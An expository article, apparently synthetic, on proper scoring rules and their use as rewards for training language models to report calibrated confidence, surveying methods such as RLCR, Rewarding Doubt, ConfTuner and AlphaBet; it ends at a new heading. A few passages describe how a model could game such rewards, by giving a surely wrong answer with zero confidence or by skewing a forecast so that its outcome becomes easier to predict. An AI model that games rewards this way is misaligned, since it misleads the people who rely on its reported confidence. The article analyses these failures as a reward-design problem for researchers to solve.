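# Proper scoring rules as training rewards for the probabilities that learning agents report

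## How a proper scoring rule rewards a stated probability

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster's stated probability against what then happened. The rule is proper if no other statement gives forecasters a higher expected score than the probability they actually believe. Such rules grew out of weather forecasting in the 1950s, and statisticians, economists and psychologists took them up later. More recently, AI researchers have also used them as training rewards. A language model, which is a program that produces text, answers a question and states how confident it is. A proper scoring rule turns that confidence and the correctness of the answer into a reward, and training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The aim is a model whose answers are right about 70% of the time when it states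 70% confidence. Whether a proper rule achieves this is disputed, because the mathematical case that honesty maximizes the expected score rests on conditions that a model in training may not meet.

A reporter is any agent, human or machine, whose stated probabilities receive a score. The report r is the probability the reporter states for an event that either happens or does not. The belief q is the probability the reporter would act on given its information, for instance when deciding which bets to take. The report can differ from the belief. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 70% chance may say 90% to sound decisive, or 50% to avoid blame.

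A scoring rule is a function S(r, y), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Higher scores are better. (Many papers flip the sign and speak of losses.) A reporter with belief q who states r expects to earn

q · S(r, 1) + (1 − q) · S(r, 0).

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no report has a higher expected score than r = q, whatever q is, and as strictly proper if every other report has a strictly lower expected score. A rule that gives the same score for every report is proper, because honesty never lowers the score, but it gives the reporter no reason to be honest. A rule that gives 1 when the outcome reported as likelier occurs, and 0 otherwise, has the same weakness. If the reporter's belief is 0.7, every report above 0.5 has an expected score of 0.7, so the reporter may as well say 0.99.

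### The Brier, log and spherical rules

Forecasters attached rough probabilities to the weather well before anyone knew how to grade them. Border's lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, trace the practice to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905. They also report that an American forecaster, E. B. Garriott, objected that the public wanted short, unequivocal forecasts.

Grading came later, and its early forms had a flaw. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring systems of the day led forecasters to play the system: it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed to take the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), square it, and add up the squares. The original version counts a yes-or-no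 event twice, once for "rain" and once for "no rain", and treats low numbers as good. The usual modern version counts it once. With the sign turned so that higher is better, the Brier score is

S(r, 1) = −(1 − r)² and S(r, 0) = −r².

Border finds Brier's own argument for this rule hard to follow, but the proof for a yes-or-no event takes one line of algebra. The expected score is −q(1 − q) − (r − q)². The reporter cannot change the first term, and the second is zero when r = q and negative otherwise, so the expected score is highest when r = q.

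The log score pays the logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to what happened:

S(r, 1) = ln r and S(r, 0) = ln(1 − r).

The statistician I. J. Good published the logarithmic scoring rule in 1952. Its scores have no lower limit, so a reporter who states 100% for something that fails to happen receives minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is −1. For events with three or more possible outcomes, it is the only strictly proper rule, apart from rescaled versions of itself, whose score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

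The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the whole forecast, treated as an arrow with coordinates r and 1 − r:

S(r, 1) = r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) and S(r, 0) = (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²).

It belongs to a family of rules that Gneiting and Raftery credit to a 1971 paper by Good.

Under the Brier score, a reporter who believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports it honestly scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an expected score of −0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the score to −0.01 if the event happens but lowers it to −0.81 if it does not, so the expected score falls to −0.25. The table gives the expected score of several reports for this belief. Its last row uses a rule that scores a report by the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

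| Rule | Report 0.5 | Report 0.7 | Report 0.9 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.250 | −0.210 | −0.250 | −0.300 |
| Log | −0.693 | −0.611 | −0.765 | −∞ |
| Spherical | 0.707 | 0.762 | 0.729 | 0.700 |
| Linear | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.660 | 0.700 |

The linear rule is improper. For a belief of 0.7, its expected score is 0.3 + 0.4r, which rises until the report r reaches 1. Anyone whose belief is above one half maximizes their expected score by reporting 1, and anyone whose belief is below one half does so by reporting 0. Penalizing the absolute difference between report and outcome creates the same incentive, because the negative of that difference equals the linear score minus 1. Gneiting and Raftery acknowledge that the linear rule is intuitively appealing but reject it, and the survey *Forecasting* (2020) lists it among improper rules that are still commonly used.

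Properness concerns whether a report matches the forecaster's belief, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.9 about a kind of event that actually happens 70% of the time. The honest report is 0.9, and the forecaster expects to score −0.09 under the Brier score, but over many such events it averages −0.25. The rule has elicited the belief, but holding that belief lowers the forecaster's score. This gives the forecaster a reason to learn, which is the effect that training relies on.

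### The convex function behind every proper rule

A single construction produces all three strictly proper rules in the table. John McCarthy, a computer scientist, stated the result in 1956, without a proof according to Border. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he gives "his actual subjective probabilities". The letter adds that the mathematician Gleason had found an error affecting the case with only two possible kinds of weather. Leonard Savage built the idea into a theory of subjective probability in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that Hendrickson and Buehler extended McCarthy's characterization to continuous quantities in the same year. Gneiting and Raftery later proved a general and simpler version.

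On a graph of expected score against the belief q, each possible report gives a straight line. For example, a report of 0.9 has expected score q · S(0.9, 1) + (1 − q) · S(0.9, 0), which is linear in q. Under a proper rule, a reporter with belief q maximizes expected score by reporting q, so the honest expected score, written G(q), follows the upper edge of all these lines. That edge never bends downward, which means G is convex.

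The construction also runs backwards. Draw any convex curve G, pick a report r, and lay a straight line along the curve so that it touches at r. The height of that line at q = 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at q = 0 is the payment if it does not. With G′(r) for the slope of the line,

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) · G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − r · G′(r).

A strictly convex curve lies above each of its touching lines except at the point of contact. If a reporter believes q but states some other r, their expected score is the height at q of the line touching the curve at r, which is less than G(q). So, apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex G in this way. There is roughly one proper rule for every such curve, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

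For the Brier score, the curve is G(q) = −q(1 − q), with slope 2q − 1. At a report of 0.9, its height is −0.09 and its slope is 0.8. At a belief of 0.7, the tangent from that point has height −0.09 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.25, the figure in the table. For the log score, G(q) is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For the spherical score, G(q) is √(q² + (1 − q)²).

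The drop from the curve to the line is what misreporting costs:

G(q) − G(r) − (q − r) · G′(r).

This quantity is the rule's divergence. It is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only for an honest report. For the Brier score the divergence is the squared distance (r − q)², so reporting 0.9 with a belief of 0.7 gives a divergence of 0.04. For the log score it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)), which is about 0.154 for the same report and belief. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric, although it is often called a distance. With a belief of 0.9 and a report of 0.7, it is only about 0.116. Savage showed that for yes-or-no events a symmetric divergence must be a function of the squared gap, which distinguishes the Brier score from other rules.

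All strictly proper rules thus have the same best report, but they differ in how much they penalize each departure from it. The penalty for a small misreport depends on how sharply G curves at that point. Under the Brier score the curvature is the same everywhere, while under the log score it is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)) and so increases toward 0 and 1. The expected log-score penalty for reporting 0.509 when one believes 0.5 is about 0.00016. For reporting 0.999 when one believes 0.99, an equally large gap, it is about 0.014, some 87 times as much. The expected Brier penalty is the same for both misreports.

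Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by Mark Schervish, connect proper scoring rules to the use of forecasts. Different people may take a precaution once the stated probability passes their own threshold, which depends on what the precaution costs and what it saves. Any proper score amounts to a weighted total of how well such people would do by following the report. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 or 1. The choice between them matters little for an ideal reporter, which is honest under either score, but it matters more for one that can only approximate the true probability.

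The shape of G also gives forecasters a reason to gather information. Under the Brier score, an honest reporter expects −0.25 with a belief of 0.5, −0.21 with 0.7, −0.09 with 0.9, and 0 when certain. More extreme beliefs earn more in expectation under any strictly proper rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike. Suppose a forecaster at 0.5 can run a test that will move the belief to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances. The test raises the expected Brier score by 0.16, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. McCarthy had this in mind from the start, since his weatherman could pay to perform experiments. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* examines which proper rule most encourages such effort, because rules that elicit the final belief equally well differ in how much effort they make worthwhile. The higher expected score for extreme beliefs is harmless as long as the reporter can become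 certain only by learning.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Beliefs are hard to observe, so researchers usually check reports against frequencies. A reporter is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it reports. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Brier noted that it rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, but that the forecasters needed to adjust their scale.

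Researchers usually summarize a language model's calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the reported probabilities into bins, for example ten bins from 0 to 1, and find the gap in each bin between the average reported probability and the observed frequency. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin. If a model states 90% a hundred times and is right seventy times, its ECE is 0.2.

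A forecaster can have a perfect ECE while knowing almost nothing. Suppose two forecasters predict rain over a hundred days, thirty of which turn out wet. One says 30% every day. The other says 90% on twenty days, of which eighteen are wet, and 15% on the other eighty, of which twelve are wet. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score separates them, averaging −0.21 for the constant forecast and −0.12 for the varied one. The earlier one-line proof explains why, with the observed frequency f in place of the belief. Among all occasions that received the same report r, the average Brier score is −f(1 − f) − (r − f)². The first term penalizes grouping together days that a better forecaster could have told apart, and the second penalizes miscalibration.

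Brier warned that a good match between stated and observed probabilities (calibration) does not establish that forecasts are useful, and that the most useful forecasts tend to be close to 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery call this closeness sharpness, and say the goal of forecasting is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

This distinction appears in real evaluations of language models. For comparison, Damani and colleagues tested a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. On a set of questions of which the model answered 63% correctly, the probe had a respectable ECE of 0.10. But its Brier score was −0.24, slightly worse than the score of about −0.23 that a person would get by saying "63%" to every question. The probe's estimates barely distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones. ECE would make a poor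 training reward because it doesn't penalize this failure, so a model could get a perfect score by reporting its average success rate for every question.

### How training uses the score

A human forecaster can read the payment rule and reason about it, but a language model in training usually gets only the rewards, which the training method has to turn into changes in behavior. In Damani and colleagues' set-up, the model writes some reasoning, an answer, and then a number such as 0.7 between two markers. It generates the number as it does any other text, by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and drawing one at random, so it may write 0.7 on one attempt at a question and 0.9 on the next.

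The standard way to train such a model is a policy gradient. In each round the model receives a question and writes its output. A program checks the answer, reads the stated number and computes the score. It then subtracts a baseline, typically the average reward on similar attempts, to see whether this attempt did better or worse than usual. Finally it adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the output becomes more likely if it beat the baseline and less likely if it fell short, by an amount in proportion to the difference. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, π(r) for the probability that the model writes the report r, b for the baseline and η for a small step size, the change in θ as far as the report is concerned is

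η · (S(r, y) − b) · ∇ ln π(r).

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that raises the chance of writing r. Averaged over many rounds, these steps move the parameters toward higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues used a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The usual form of GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the baseline by the spread of the rewards in the group.

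Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in a batch apart and answers 70% of them correctly. It reports a probability of 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The average Brier reward is −0.21 for 0.7 and −0.25 for 0.9, so with a baseline of −0.23, reports of 0.7 average 0.02 above the baseline and reports of 0.9 average 0.02 below it. Yet in the 70% of cases where the answer is right, 0.9 gets the better reward, −0.01 against −0.09. The report of 0.7 does better on average because it loses much less in the other 30%, −0.49 against −0.81. A policy gradient estimate therefore needs enough wrong answers in its sample to distinguish that advantage from noise.

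Training a model to state its confidence differs from the way language models first learn to predict text. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the objective in that first stage is already a proper scoring rule, the log score, applied to the probabilities the model assigns to the next piece of text. Those probabilities are numbers inside the program, so the training method can calculate exactly how each parameter affects them. When a model is trained to state its confidence, the method instead tries out whole reports and reinforces the ones that earned high rewards. The update uses the text the model wrote and the outcome, but not the model's beliefs, so any link between the report and what the model would act on has to arise during training.

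### What the theorem assumes

The result that honesty maximizes the expected score depends on five assumptions. The literature states some of them explicitly, but others are easy to miss because a salaried weather forecaster meets them without trying.

1. The reporter maximizes its expected score exactly. Border builds this into the set-up by supposing that the expert cares about nothing else. A policy gradient only moves toward higher reward, in small and noisy steps, and the model may be unable to produce the right number for every question at once.

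2. The reporter's reward is the score, or a positive linear function of it. Doubling every payment or adding a fixed bonus changes nothing. Other alterations can undo properness, including some that look innocent. Meteorologists often restate a score as a percentage improvement over a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery note that the resulting "skill score" is generally improper even when the original rule was proper. The reporter's own attitude to risk can have a similar effect, since, as Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, observes, proper rules implicitly assume an agent who is neutral toward risk.

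3. The reporter chooses only the report. The event is given, and the reporter cannot swap it for an easier one. A language model that states confidence in its own answer also picks the answer. Under the Brier score alone, an answer sure to be wrong with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, the maximum, while an honest 70% earns −0.21. Damani and colleagues raise this worry themselves, and their reward includes a separate payment for being right.

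4. No rival's score matters. The reporter's pay depends on its own report and the outcome. A prize for the best score in a group breaks this condition, because a forecaster who has to finish first may do better with a bold report than with an honest one.

5. The report does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers consult the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then depends on the report, and the reporter can raise its expected score by choosing a prediction that makes the outcome easier to predict.

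## The view that a strictly proper reward is enough

Researchers who train models with proper scoring rules want to fix a weakness in the usual reward. Most training in step-by-step reasoning uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, so a model that has no idea should guess. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model then answered 63% of the questions correctly but nearly always stated a confidence above 90%. On six other sets of questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 afterwards.

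A simple fix is to give partial reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, the model should answer whenever its belief in the answer is above 0.5. But this reward doesn't distinguish a belief of 0.55 from one of 0.95, whereas a strictly proper score does. Damani and colleagues also tried the reward for abstaining. When they told the model trained on it to answer every question and state a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than under RLVR (0.37).

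Ordinary supervised training would also need a correct probability for each question, and nobody knows the true chance that a given model will get a given question right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, list the substitutes that researchers have used: the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions, the agreement among repeated answers, and a model's own judgment of how confident an answer sounds. They consider all of these either inaccurate or expensive. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, add that the quality of such targets limits how good the trained model's confidence estimates can be.

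A proper score can be computed from the model's report and the outcome, which the training program already collects, so nobody has to supply a target probability. A model that cannot tell its questions apart gets the highest average reward by reporting its overall success rate. If it later learns to separate the easy questions from the hard ones, it can raise its score further by reporting a different probability for each group. The same reward therefore corrects overconfidence and encourages discrimination. Bani-Harouni and colleagues state without reservation that the optimal policy under their reward (the best possible way for the model to choose its reports) is perfectly calibrated.

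### Betting on an answer already given

Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe their method, Rewarding Doubt, as a betting game. The model first answers a question. With that answer fixed, it then writes a whole number from 0 to 10 for its confidence. The reward is the log score, with a 9 counting as a report of 0.9. Training acts only on the confidence, so the model cannot gain by changing its answer. The program rescales the rewards to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't change the best report. It also sets a lower limit on the logarithm to avoid infinite penalties, a change that Bani-Harouni and colleagues consider minor.

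A model that is right 63% of the time and always bets 9 has an average log score of −0.92. If it always bets 6, the average rises to −0.66. To do better, it has to bet high on some questions and low on others.

The main experiment used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The training method was Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy gradient method. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The reports also became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for random numbers and 1 for perfect separation. It rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

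The best method that needs no training sampled ten answers and measured how far they agreed, which gave an ECE of 0.113. A trained probe, a small network that estimated from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right, had an ECE of 0.019. This was slightly better than Rewarding Doubt's, though the probe's AUROC of 0.82 was lower. Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more models, and the probe had the lower ECE on all of them, including Qwen2.5-3B, where it scored 0.019 against 0.148. The prompts differed, so the two methods did not judge identical answers, but the pattern is consistent. Like Rewarding Doubt, the probe learns only from whether answers were right, so outcomes evidently contain enough information for good calibration. The difficulty seems to be getting the model itself to state the right probability.

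They also trained on QAMPARI, where each question has several correct answers and the model attaches a confidence to each answer it gives. ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 25.5% to 24.8%.

How well the skill transferred depended on the task. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, the model trained on trivia had an ECE of 0.115, against 0.448 for the untrained model and 0.210 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, ECE did not improve (0.293 against 0.282 for the untrained model), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The trained model's reported probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones somewhat better, but they did not match its success rate on the new task.

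### Training the answer and the confidence together

Rewarding Doubt leaves the model's ability to answer questions as it was. Damani and colleagues wanted to improve the answers at the same time, so they added the Brier score to the ordinary correctness reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With r for the stated confidence, the reward is

1 − (1 − r)² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one.

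A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90%, −0.25 at 50% and 0 at 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward favors choosing the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting the probability that it is right. Before stating its confidence, the model also writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer.

The training data was designed so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. Each of the 20,000 HotpotQA questions came with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, these included both paragraphs needed for the answer, for another third only one, and for the rest neither. To earn a high reward, a model therefore has to detect whether the necessary facts are there.

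On held-out questions of the same kind, RLCR was about as accurate as RLVR (62.1% against 63.0%) and had an ECE of 0.03 against 0.37. The best alternative was a classifier, a second copy of the language model that Damani and colleagues trained separately to judge the RLVR model's answers. It had an ECE of 0.07 but requires running two models instead of one. On six unseen sets of questions, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21, against 0.46 for RLVR and 0.24 for the best classifier, and was slightly more accurate than RLVR. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

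Averages over several tasks can also mislead in either direction. On CommonsenseQA, all the methods were about 90% accurate, so the RLVR model, which reports high confidence on everything, appeared well calibrated there by accident.

In a second set of models, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 under RLVR to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). This time the classifiers matched RLCR on ECE and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Damani and colleagues closed that gap by first training the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty that a stronger model had written. But this variant's accuracy on unseen tasks dropped to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. It often found the correct answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt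 that told it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Damani and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with both models. Asking the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

Another comparison by Damani and colleagues is less favorable to the general view. They trained only the RLVR model's analysis and confidence with the Brier score, leaving its answers alone as Rewarding Doubt does. ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. The average Brier score was −0.24, which the model would also have received by stating its overall success rate of 62% for every question. The reward was strictly proper, and a higher score was possible, since RLCR's reports on the same task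 reached −0.21 with an AUROC of 0.69. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLVR may have left the model's outputs with too little variety for further training to be effective.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026), who were not part of the original group, trained three models on mathematics problems with RLCR as a baseline for their own method. Compared with RLVR, RLCR lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.40 to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.32 to 0.16 for the newer Qwen3-8B, and from 0.35 to 0.29 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ECE fell further on unseen tasks, from about 0.5 to between 0.20 and 0.28. The claim about accuracy held up less well, because the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 59.5% to 52.1%, while the two Qwen models lost 2.0 and 0.6 percentage points.

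Lee and Lee's method also has the model report a second number, c, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. The reward is the same as in RLCR, minus a multiple of (r − c)² when the answer is right and minus a multiple of c² when it is wrong. This reward is not proper, because it favors keeping c low in case the answer is wrong, and then lowering r to stay close to c. If both multiples are 1 and the model assigns its answer a 70% chance of being right, the best reports are about 0.58 for r and 0.40 for c. Even so, the method had a lower ECE than RLCR for all three models, both on mathematics and on unseen tasks. A likely explanation is that the models were still overconfident after RLCR, so a reward that favors understatement happened to move their reports in the right direction. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that the reward's properness caused it.

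### Computing the score over every possible report

Both of the methods above use a policy gradient, which learns only from the reports the model happens to write. Li and colleagues avoid this trial and error. When the model is about to state its confidence, a program can read off the probabilities it assigns to all the tokens (pieces of text) from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues' method, ConfTuner, uses these directly. If w₀, w₁, …, w₁₀₀ are those probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then the quantity to minimize is

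w₀ (y − 0)² + w₁ (y − 0.01)² + … + w₁₀₀ (y − 1)².

Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score. It is the average penalty the model would incur if it drew its report at random from its own distribution. ConfTuner calculates this average exactly, along with the effect of each parameter on it, whereas a policy gradient estimates the average from samples.

They prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token nearest to the true chance of being right. The algebra is the same as for the ordinary Brier score. The expected penalty for a token grows with its squared distance from the true chance, so putting any probability on a token farther away raises the average. If the true chance is 0.667, the model should write 67 every time.

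This means training takes little data and compute. ConfTuner needed 2,000 HotpotQA questions, one answer to each, and four minutes on four graphics processors. One training run of Rewarding Doubt took seven days on one processor of the same type, though it used much more data.

Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with the untrained models, with an average over three separate prompts, and with two earlier training methods, SaySelf and LACIE. SaySelf estimates confidence from the agreement among many sampled answers. LACIE learns from pairs of responses after a listener model has judged how confident each one sounds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.480 for the untrained model, 0.295 for the better of the two earlier training methods, and 0.041 for ConfTuner. Among the four unseen sets of questions, ConfTuner improved most on trivia (from 0.190 to 0.039) and on TruthfulQA, a set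 of questions that invite common misconceptions (from 0.377 to 0.196). It hardly improved on StrategyQA, where the model has to work out the reasoning steps itself (from 0.147 to 0.139).

The gains from ConfTuner's training carried over when Li and colleagues asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage. The average AUROC was 0.65, against 0.57 for the untrained model. They also trained the Llama model to judge answers from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Its reports on those answers had an average ECE of 0.097, against 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. Li and colleagues then sent the answers with the lowest confidence to GPT-4o for revision. For the same number of revisions, accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher when they chose the answers using ConfTuner's reports instead of the untrained model's.

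The other two models show how much the result depends on the starting point. The table gives each method's ECE on questions similar to its training questions, and the "before" column gives the original model's ECE.

| Method | Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt | Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.03 |
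| Rewarding Doubt | Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| RLCR | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| RLCR | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ConfTuner | Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| ConfTuner | Ministral-8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.10 |
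| ConfTuner | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Every row improves, across several model families and two scoring rules, which substantially supports the view. But the models ended at very different distances from the best report, which is the same in every row according to the theorems. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B ended at 0.03, 0.13 and 0.42 under the three methods. Li and colleagues themselves say that good calibration in practice depends on data quality, model architecture and how the optimization proceeds, and that a proper rule supplies only the objective.

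### Forecasting events that have not happened

In all these experiments, the model reports how likely its own answer is to be correct, and the question is one that somebody can already settle. Forecasting is closer to the weather bureau's original problem, because the event is given, its outcome is unknown when the model reports, and the probability is the output that is wanted. The argument from missing targets is also strongest for forecasting, since an election or an interest-rate decision happens only once and nobody ever learns its true probability.

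In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters released in July 2025, to forecast such events. They used 1,028 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model made forecasts for each event on several dates before the result was known, 3,965 in total. All the dates fell between August 2025 and February 2026, after the model's release, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. On each date it could search and read only the news articles published by then, and it could run small calculations before assigning a probability to each possible outcome. The reward was the forecast's Brier score, less a penalty for badly formatted output.

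A forecaster that has to find its own evidence can miss relevant articles or draw the wrong probability from the ones it retrieves. Ye and colleagues prove that a strictly proper score penalizes both failures. The forecaster's regret, the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best achievable, equals the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap, each averaged over cases. The information gap is the divergence between the probability that all the available articles support and the probability that the retrieved articles support. The reporting gap is the divergence between the probability that the retrieved articles support and the one the forecaster reports.

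Suppose a forecaster keeps finding the same kind of inconclusive article. The full archive would support a probability of 0.8 in half of these cases and 0.4 in the other half, so the articles found support 0.6. If the forecaster reports 0.9, the squared distance from the best forecast, which is the one the full archive supports, is 0.01 in the first half of the cases and 0.25 in the second, or 0.13 on average. The information gap is 0.04 of this, since 0.6 is always 0.2 away from the best forecast, and better searching can reduce it. The other 0.09 is the reporting gap, the squared distance between 0.6 and 0.9, which more honest reporting can reduce. The reward can be calculated from the forecast and the outcome, without knowing the probability supported by the full archive or by the articles found, and one outcome can score the forecasts from every date.

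Ye and colleagues tested AlphaBet on events from March to May 2026. They report the Brier loss in its original form, which sums the squared gaps between forecast and result over all possible outcomes and runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). On Forecast-Dojo, a benchmark of 230 Polymarket events, training lowered the loss from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of forecasts whose most likely outcome came true from 41.6% to 50.5%. On FutureX, a benchmark from a different group, the loss fell from 0.612 to 0.528 and accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%. The trained model's losses are close to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model from Anthropic, which had losses of 0.624 and 0.497 with the same search tools. The market's own prices still gave better forecasts on Forecast-Dojo, where the model's average log score was 0.73 below the market's before training and 0.40 below it afterward.

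To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues took the articles that each version of the model had retrieved and had both versions forecast from each set. With the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower than the original's. With the same forecaster, the articles that the trained model had found lowered the loss by 0.011 to 0.016, including for two other models that had no part in the training. Most of the improvement was therefore in the reported probabilities. Part of it did not depend on evidence. With no articles to read, the original model had a loss of 0.801, worse than the 0.771 from giving every outcome the same probability, and the trained model had a loss of 0.765. The trained model had learned, among other things, to give less confident forecasts when it had no evidence.

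Turtel and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future*, and Chandak and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling open-ended reasoning to predict the future*, had already trained forecasters on outcomes. Chandak and colleagues named their system OpenForecaster. According to Ye and colleagues, both projects gave the model a prepared set of evidence for a single date, so neither trained it to search. OpenForecaster's reward is nearly the same as RLCR's. The model names an outcome and a confidence, and the reward comes to the Brier score plus 2 for a correct answer, whereas RLCR adds 1.

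Ye and colleagues retrained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method on 52,183 questions that they generated from news articles. The loss fell from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but rose from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo. They attribute the rise to less research, since the retrained model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with the original's 12.4. The output format probably also contributed. OpenForecaster gives a probability for only one outcome, so Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. Forecast-Dojo events have about eight possible outcomes on average, and this format cannot show when only two of them are likely.

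### Which assumptions the experiments put to the test

No experiment so far has let a report affect its outcome. A trivia answer is right or wrong whatever confidence the model reports, and AlphaBet's training events were over before the model made its forecasts. The proof that splits regret into two gaps also assumes that the outcome does not depend on the forecaster. That assumption is reasonable for events that have already happened, but less so when traders or officials read the forecaster's probabilities while the question is still open. The experiments also do not cover competition, since no model's reward depended on doing better than another forecaster.

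Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner set up training so that the assumption holds and the reporter chooses only the report. AlphaBet's questions are also given in advance. Only RLCR and OpenForecaster train the model to choose an answer along with its confidence, and both depend on the extra reward for correct answers to make the model give the answer it thinks most likely to be correct.

Damani and colleagues used GRPO, as did Ye and colleagues, but both teams removed the step that divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues had removed the same step earlier. Ye and colleagues found that restoring it made the probabilities worse and left accuracy about the same. The good results therefore came from combining a strictly proper score with a modified training algorithm, and they may not hold with the standard one.

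## The view that the training algorithm decides what is reported

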